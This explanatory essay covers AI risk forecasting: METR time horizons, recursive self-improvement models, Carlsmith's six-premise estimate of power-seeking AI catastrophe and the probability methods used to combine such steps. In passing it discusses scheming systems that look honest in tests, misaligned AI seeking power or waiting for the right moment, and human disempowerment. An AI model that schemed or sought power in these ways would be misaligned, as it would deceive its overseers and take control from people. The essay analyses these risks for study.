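Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that evolution, brains and AI training use computation in such different ways that knowing how much one needs barely helps to estimate how much another needs. The amount an AI needs depends on the training method, and researchers keep inventing new ones. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict computers as powerful as the brain by about 2010. Yudkowsky expected powerful AI sooner than Cotra did.

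By 2022, developers had used more than 10²⁴ calculations in a single training run without producing transformative AI, and 10⁴¹ is more than a trillion times the number used in any run so far. The true requirement could be almost anywhere in between, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the anchors are too far apart to be much use. But Cotra was right that more computation would bring large gains.

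In 2022 she moved her median forward to about 2040, and she has since come to expect much faster progress. She changed her mind because of what AI systems could do rather than any new knowledge about brains. Early in 2026, after joining the evaluation nonprofit METR, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that software forecasts she had made that January "already feel much too conservative". By November she thought some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", though she wanted far more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

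### Extending the task horizon

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. It then fits a curve to an agent's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has an even chance, so h is its 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

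Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take log₂(2,000/12), or about 7.4 doublings. METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days since 2019. If horizons double every 89 days, they will reach 2,000 hours in 1.8 years, in late 2027, but if they double every 196 days, that will take 4 years, until early 2030.

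The starting point is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6, and an 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) of about 70 minutes.

| Starting horizon for Opus 4.6 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Years at 89 days each | Years at 131 days | Years at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.6 hours (top of the interval) | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
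| 12 hours (central estimate) | 7.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 8.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 70 minutes (80% success) | 10.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and METR can't find an agent's limit without tasks the agent fails. METR's David Rein has stressed how noisy the result is, Understanding AI reports. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Nearly all of the extrapolation to 2,000 hours lies above that point.

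METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

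Even where the measurements are reliable, a doubling isn't a fixed amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the trend since 2023 may overstate progress. But horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour in February 2025, and going from there to 12 hours in a year is one doubling about every 100 days.

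The trend also holds when the human times are estimated differently. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allows for uncertainty in those times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. The doubling time matters more, and the chart can't show what it will be in the future. METR finds that an exponential fits the record better than a straight line does, but an exponential looks the same as the early part of a curve that later flattens out.

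### From benchmark tasks to real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people whose times serve as the human baseline also lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the task for a living. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every eight-hour piece of a professional's job.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam says he thinks this gap is large and growing. According to Naam, data from inside the companies suggest that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give 80% horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would add five doublings, or 1.2 years if each takes 89 days and 2.7 years if each takes 196.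 But Naam finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks implied. If he is right, forecasts for real research should not use the benchmark doubling time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports rapid improvement in how often agents succeed at research tasks. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

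These results make a benchmark horizon of 2,000 hours by 2030 quite plausible, but they are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. A system with that horizon would succeed half the time at well-specified software projects that take a person a year. It might still be poor at choosing which projects are worth doing, and it might not far exceed the best humans at anything. METR's chart doesn't show what horizon would correspond to superintelligence, so anyone who uses it to predict when superintelligence will arrive has to add a theory of how the two are related.

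### When self-improvement speeds up

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". If he was right, extrapolating past trends would greatly underestimate later progress.

Keep the amount of computing hardware fixed. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much a system can do with that hardware, and let Q be all the research that anyone has put into improving it so far. Suppose that

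S = Q^r

so that each doubling of total research doubles the software level r times. If AI systems do the research, and better software makes them proportionally more productive, research accumulates at a rate

dQ/dt = S = Q^r

in suitable units. To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems work twice as fast. The time it takes changes by a factor of

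2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1, even though AI is improving itself in both cases. In the next table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.3 years |
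| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |

At r = 2 the equation implies infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years, which is impossible because no program can use fixed hardware with unlimited efficiency. The value of r would have to fall eventually, so an explosion in this model is a burst of growth that ends at some unknown point.

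### How strong the feedback is

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, in their 2025 analysis *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* If one spreads probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, about 58% of it lies above 1. They estimated a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into less than one.

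The simple model assumes that 1% better software produces 1% more research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate this link. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates without more people or hardware only if the product is above 1.

The first quantity is the return to research, which plays the role of r. On a path of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors set it to 1 because efficiency and effort had both been roughly tripling every year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, and take this effect to be 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The last is how much more research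 a company gets done for each extra point, which would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. The gain per point is then ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9%, and the product of the three quantities is 1 × 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56. With people and hardware held constant, each doubling of software would take about 35% longer than the last.

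Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gains, which would make the feedback weaker still. But they also think each new ECI point is worth more than earlier ones, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect. The result also assumes a return to research of 1. If the return were 2, the threshold would fall to about 7.7%, and the same survey would imply that AI progress was already self-sustaining. The conclusion changes at a return of about 1.8, well inside the range Davidson and Houlden considered.

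Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its data in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

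A doubled pace doesn't mean the product is above 1. Anthropic was also spending more, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that rapid progress can happen without self-amplifying feedback, and that such feedback can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Researchers would need to know how much AI contributes when other inputs stay the same to tell these cases apart.

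### The singularity hypothesis

In a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad rejects the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI systems would soon become far more intelligent than humans. He argues that such fast growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs strong evidence, and that most of what we know about research suggests that growth slows down.

Thorstad's best-known evidence comes from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace, because good ideas had become harder to find. Even so, the return to research, r, was around 5, well above 1, since chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by only about 7%. If better chips had raised research effort in proportion, progress in chips would have accelerated sharply.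 They didn't, because people were still doing most of the research. The example therefore supports Thorstad's scepticism less than the 18-fold increase suggests, although a return of 5 for chips doesn't imply a similar one for AI software.

Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains, for instance in chess ratings. How disappointing these gains are depends on the scale. Under the rating formula, every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten (counting draws as half a win), so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the broader point that a benchmark may rank systems correctly without showing how much better one is than another. This undermines claims of explosive growth as much as claims of diminishing returns.

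His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's computation, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The run still needs 50.5% of the original computation, so it becomes less than twice as efficient overall. AI would then have to improve the other process too. Research may also need experiments that take a lot of computing, or judgement that only people have, and METR's November results suggest that judgement is still a weakness for AI. Some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs, so holding hardware fixed would prevent those gains.

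A defender of the hypothesis can reply that software has already improved a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the computation needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, on its basic training measure. That is more than nine doublings of efficiency, so another ten would not be absurd. But companies were adding researchers and chips throughout those years. A forecast of superintelligence within months of automating research depends on r staying above 1 for many doublings while only the AI improves. Nobody has observed how r behaves under those conditions, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown it would stay above 1 for that long. Given the estimates so far, though, it would be a mistake to treat such a burst of growth as a remote possibility.

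### What a capability curve can't supply

None of these methods shows what goals the system would have. METR measures whether an agent completes tasks that someone else has set, so an honest system and an equally capable scheming one that always did its best in tests would have the same time horizon. Faster progress could leave developers less time to find out whether their system was scheming.

We also can't tell from a capability curve whether people could supervise the system. Supervisors can use AI tools, so the gap between their abilities and the system's matters more than the system's absolute level. In 2025, Engels and colleagues tried to extrapolate how often supervision succeeds as that gap widens. The difficulty of supervision also depends on the kind of work being checked. Someone who could never have found a winning chess combination can often check it in a minute, but checking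 a year's worth of unfamiliar software for a hidden flaw might take longer than writing it.

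## Combining steps into a probability of failure

To get a probability of failure from arguments about a superintelligence's goals and capabilities, someone has to decide which events would lead to failure, estimate the chance of each and combine the results. In the best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) splits one path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability.

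### Carlsmith's six premises

The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. They also make plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. He asks whether six things will be true by 2070:

- Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
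- Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build them.
- Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
- High-impact failure (65%): some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
- Disempowerment (40%): this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
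- Catastrophe (95%): the loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The probability that all six are true is then the product

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

With Carlsmith's numbers, this is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

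or about 5%. The 65% for high-impact failure is therefore not his estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. That is the product of the first four numbers, 13.5%.

Carlsmith puts only a 40% probability on safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, because a system has to be safe only in the situations it meets, not in every possible one. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and developers to have good reasons not to release a system they can't trust. But if safe systems do turn out to be much harder to build, he thinks somebody will probably release a dangerous one, since some developers will be less careful than others and the rest will feel pressure to keep up.

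His 40% estimate for disempowerment reflects a similar balance. People might well contain AI systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies could recall products, governments could pass new laws, and a bad enough scare might even lead to a worldwide ban on some systems. On the other hand, AI might improve too quickly for any of this to happen in time, and careful developers might lose out to careless ones if safety is expensive. Some misaligned systems might also keep behaving well until other systems had caused enough disruption to make seeking power worth the risk.

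Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact total. He says that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Modest increases to three of them would be enough, since raising timelines to 80%, alignment difficulty to 55% and disempowerment to 50% gives 10.9%.

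The first two premises also look more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, because companies are competing to build AI agents that carry out long plans. If both are true, multiplying his other four probabilities gives 9.9%.

### The premises that divide people

Open Philanthropy requested reviews of Carlsmith's report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) links to twelve of them, including ones by Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad. Nate Soares put the overall risk above 77%, while Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Estimates can be this far apart because differences at each step multiply. Six answers of 96% multiply to 78%, and six answers of 7.6% multiply to about one in five million.

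A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* laughed at Thorstad's estimate of one in five million. Another replied that extreme probabilities aren't wrong in principle, since anyone who spreads belief over millions of possibilities must give most of them a tiny probability. That is true, but an estimate this low needs strong reasons for several of the steps.

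The company Good Judgment later put the same six premises to a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Carlsmith reports their final answers, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The next table compares their answers with his original numbers and those of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a reviewer who later worked at OpenAI.

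| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but they were far less worried about what would happen next. They disagreed most over disempowerment, which Carlsmith considered eight times as likely as they did. So the superforecasters mostly accept that people will build such systems and have trouble aligning them, but expect people to regain control.

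Part of the gap comes from differing ethical views. Someone can think that AI systems will take power permanently and still doubt that this would be a catastrophe, because the systems might create a good future. Aschenbrenner's 50% partly reflects his view that their values would probably be only slightly wrong, and might be better than ours. Failure, as defined at the start, includes any permanent loss of human control, so estimating its probability doesn't require the last premise, that the loss would be a catastrophe. Without that premise, Carlsmith's product is 5.4%, Aschenbrenner's is 1.0% and the superforecasters' is 0.5%.

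Carlsmith says he has moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments did not persuade him and he is unsure how much to trust their forecasts about the distant future. One participant in a separate forecasting tournament objected to his description of superforecasters as people who had engaged with the arguments in some depth, because participants in at least one of the tournament's groups hardly argued at all.

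### Adding up the routes

Carlsmith's chain describes one way to fail. Engineers who want to count several ways often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Where a failure needs several events together, the tree joins them with an "and" gate, and their conditional probabilities multiply. Where any one of several events is enough, it joins them with an "or" gate. If those events are independent, the probability that at least one happens is

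1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

For example, vaccines in a clinic's freezer spoil if the power fails (5% a year) and the backup generator doesn't start (10%), which has a combined probability of 0.5%. They also spoil if somebody leaves the door open (2%) and nobody notices in time (25%), which is another 0.5%, or if the thermostat breaks (1%). The probability of losing the vaccines in a given year is 1 − 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.99, or about 2%. A manager who considered only power cuts would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

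Multiplying probabilities at an "and" gate can also give the wrong answer when the events share a cause. If half the power cuts come from floods that also ruin the generator, the chance that it fails during a power cut is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. The first route alone then has a probability of 2.75%.

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied fault trees to superintelligence in 2017. They mapped combinations of events that could lead a self-improving AI to cause a catastrophe, and measures that might interrupt those events. They took the structure from published arguments about AI risk and offered it as a basis for later calculations.

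Because other routes to failure exist, the product of the probabilities in a single chain is a lower bound on the total probability of failure. Suppose the chain has a probability of 5% and two other routes have 3% and 2%. If the routes are independent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 9.7%. If no two of them can happen together, it is 10%. If the other two happen only when the first does, it is 5%. However the routes are related, the total is at least 5%, provided that the estimate for the chain is correct.

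Carlsmith accepts that his estimate is a lower bound in this sense. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that doesn't meet his definition might seek power anyway. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. That adjustment covers only power-seeking by AI before 2070, so it leaves out, for instance, people who use AI to seize power for themselves.

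Listing routes can also inflate an estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If ten independent routes to disaster each get a modest-sounding 10%, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. If the true figure for each is 2%, that chance is 18%. An analyst who keeps thinking of new routes and won't give any of them less than a few per cent can make almost any disaster look likely.

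### The multiple-stage fallacy

A long chain of steps can make almost any outcome look unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from the 2016 American election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

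By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver's method would have given him at most 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A fuller copy of the article says Silver may have been right to think in advance that Trump would probably lose. His mistake was to give Trump only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages, even assuming he had survived the first four.

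A simple model illustrates the mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong and survives each stage with a probability of 95%, and a 90% chance that he is weak and survives each with a probability of 45%. His chance of surviving the first stage is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45, or 50%. But strong candidates are far more likely to survive several stages, so if he survives four, the chance that he is strong rises from 10% to 69%. His chance of surviving the last two is then 68%, close to the markets' figure. His chance of surviving all six, judged at the beginning, is 8.1%, five times Silver's estimate.

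In Trump's case, the stages were also connected more directly. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) notes that by January he had lasted long enough for the party's rules to start working in his favour.

The same thing could happen in Carlsmith's chain. A world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage is probably one where alignment is hard, governments are slow and companies are reckless, all of which make disempowerment more likely. Carlsmith's 40% is supposed to take this into account, but it is difficult to imagine learning four surprising things and then estimate the probability of a fifth.

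The number of steps also matters. Someone who never gives a step more than 90%, for fear of sounding overconfident, will get at most 53% for six steps and 12% for twenty, even if every step is practically certain. Yudkowsky, as quoted in another copy of *Multiple stage fallacy*, concludes that people who won't assign very high probabilities can drive the chance of anything towards zero by dividing it into enough stages. He says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to.

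The advice not to list the steps goes too far. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so if a chain gives the wrong answer, at least one of its numbers must be wrong or one of its steps unnecessary. Leaving the steps out doesn't remove these problems. Someone who says "10%" without explanation still needs a view on whether people would regain control after a disaster, but nobody else can see it or argue with it. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith says that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires.

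Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them, was to work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he wanted it to work, and that before he built the model he chose the probability at which he would sign up. He thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how much can go wrong.

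A practical check is to estimate the same event in several ways and see whether the answers agree. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises instead of six (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, but he admits this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in six steps. Good Judgment's superforecasters seemed less consistent, giving an overall probability of 1%, five times the 0.2% implied by their median answers.

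Some of that gap may be arithmetic, though, because the product of people's median answers can differ from the median of their individual products. If one person answers two questions with 90% and 20%, a second with 20% and 90%, and a third with 20% and 20%, the median answer to each question is 20%, and the product of those medians is 4%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 18%, 18% and 4%, which have a median of 18%.

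### When the steps are uncertain

Carlsmith gives a single probability for each step, but he might be unsure whether the one for alignment difficulty should be 10% or 80%. Risk analysts call this kind of doubt "parameter uncertainty."

Suppose an applicant for a building permit needs the approval of four officials. Each official is equally likely to be strict, approving 10% of applications, or easy-going, approving 90%. The officials are independent, and the applicant doesn't know which are strict.

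| Easy-going officials | How often this happens | Chance of getting the permit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 65.6% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

The mean of these chances, weighted by how often each case happens, is 6.3%. This is the same as 0.5⁴, which the applicant would get by using the average of 50% for every official. The median is much lower, at 0.8%, because one strict official is enough to ruin an application. All four officials are easy-going in only one case in sixteen, and that case contributes two thirds of the mean.

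The mean is the right figure for betting on the permit, since about 63 applicants in every thousand will get one. The median describes a typical applicant's prospects but is a bad guide to betting. An applicant who can find out which officials are strict before paying an architect needs the whole table, because going ahead is worthwhile if all four are easy-going and probably not otherwise.

The health economist Alex Bates applied this kind of analysis to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps. This version had no deadline, assumed that someone had invented AGI, and included a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task. When Bates pooled the answers to each question and multiplied the results, he got a risk of 18.7%. The respondents' direct estimates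 of the same risk came to 23.2%, so in this group splitting the question into steps lowered the answer only slightly.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one he picked a random respondent's answer to every question and multiplied the six answers. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave a risk of 50% or more. His headline figure was 1.6%. He concluded that the risk of AI catastrophe is probably low, although 1.6% would still be too high for his comfort.

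The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each simulated risk into odds, multiplies all 5,000 together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back into a probability. Some forecasters like to combine different people's estimates this way, but it doesn't give the right price for a bet. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9.1%, but a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the disaster happens is 25.5 cents, based on the ordinary average of 25.5%.

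If one simulation in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, as in Bates's results, those simulations alone add at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, to the average. So if the simulations represent equally likely possible worlds, the total risk can't be 1.6%. The ordinary average across the simulations was just under 10%. Bates concedes that people could argue over whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and says the spread matters more than any average.

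He took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of aliens. If ten billion alien civilisations and none are equally likely, the average is five billion, but finding none would not be surprising. The mean is misleading there because the question is whether the number is zero. For AI, the question is whether one event will happen, and the overall probability of that event is the mean of its possible probabilities.

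The simulations also treat the steps as unrelated, so they can combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of disempowerment. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the answers are correlated. In the permit example, if a minister secretly instructs all four officials to be strict or all four to be easy-going, with equal probability, the mean rises from 6.3% to 33%. Very low answers also have a large effect. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, his headline figure rose to around 7%.

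The spread of answers shows how much 42 people disagree, which could be because some of them have thought harder than others. It isn't clear that it also describes different possible worlds. Someone who answers 50% may think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, or may think the outcome depends on what developers do. These views call for very different policies, but the simulation treats them identically.

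Bates is right, however, that the spread can show where to look for more information. His simulations with high and low overall risk differed most on whether an AI would be deliberately given a catastrophic task and whether power-seeking would grow into disempowerment. Self-described experts also differed most from other respondents on the second question, with a pooled answer of 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents. Carlsmith and the superforecasters were furthest apart on the same question, so better evidence about whether people could regain control would probably narrow the disagreement more than better forecasts of when AI will arrive.

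### Risk models since 2025

More recent work tries to bring AI closer to the standards of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as two connected tasks: mapping the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, and then estimating how likely and how severe each path is. They argue that existing work on AI usually does only one of these, and that many published scenarios cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and omit parts of the path.

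Most published estimates score AI systems on what they can do, such as finding security flaws. Touzet and colleagues treat these scores as inputs to a risk model. To turn a score into a risk estimate, an analyst also has to know who would use the system, what they would attack and how well the defences would hold.

Their main technical improvement on a simple chain is to represent dependencies explicitly. One tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of outcomes of the events that directly influence it. A network for the building permit would include the minister's instruction and make all four officials' decisions depend on it. A network for AI could do the same with the difficulty of alignment, which affects several of Carlsmith's premises. Analysts can then run simulations that, unlike Bates's, sample related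 values jointly, and they can update the network after incidents and new tests.

The inputs come from test results, incident records and expert judgement. Touzet and colleagues want analysts to question experts in a structured way, check how accurate their probabilities are, and report the uncertainty. This should work best for harms such as cyberattacks, where investigators can compare a model's predictions with past cases. The permanent loss of human control has no past cases, so someone building a network would still have to choose between Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment and the superforecasters' 5%.

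## Allowing for errors in the argument itself

Carlsmith and the superforecasters put different numbers on the same six premises, but those premises could themselves be a poor description of how AI would cause a catastrophe. Multiplying them can't allow for this, because the answer is only the probability of catastrophe if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

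P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The experts who make an argument supply only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Their readers have to estimate the chance that it is flawed, P(not A), and the risk in that case, P(X | not A).

Suppose that experts calculate a one in a billion chance of some catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in their argument, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if there is one. The reader's probability should be

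0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the experts had calculated one in a trillion instead, the reader's answer would have changed by only 0.1%.

### Where arguments go wrong

Parameter uncertainty covers only doubts about the numbers that go into a model. Ord and his co-authors want to include every kind of mistake, so they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newton's mechanics. The model would describe the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the planets, and the calculations would work out whether the asteroid hits. A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly right, only accurate enough for the purpose. If mistakes in calculation are independent of the rest, then

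P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

With probabilities of 99%, 95% and 98%, for example, the argument has a 92% chance of being sound.

Each part has failed in practice. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo designers had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. Ord and colleagues class Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old as a failure of theory, since nobody knew then that radioactivity heats the planet. Geophysicists now blame his model more, because it ignored the churning of hot rock under the crust. This case shows that it isn't always obvious which part has failed.

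Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments fail by looking at error rates in research and medicine. One analysis of medical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

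These rates are only loosely relevant, since a rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion and many papers with fatal flaws are never retracted because nobody notices. But the rates come from fields where people can check each other's results against data. Arguments about the goals of a superintelligence can't be checked that way, and experts who have read them closely still disagree about whether they work. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw would be far too low an estimate for any of them.

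### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues wrote their paper while physicists were preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a tiny black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that turns ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe, many of them more energetic, without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see.

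One team used this reasoning to put the risk from strangelets at an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the team calculated.

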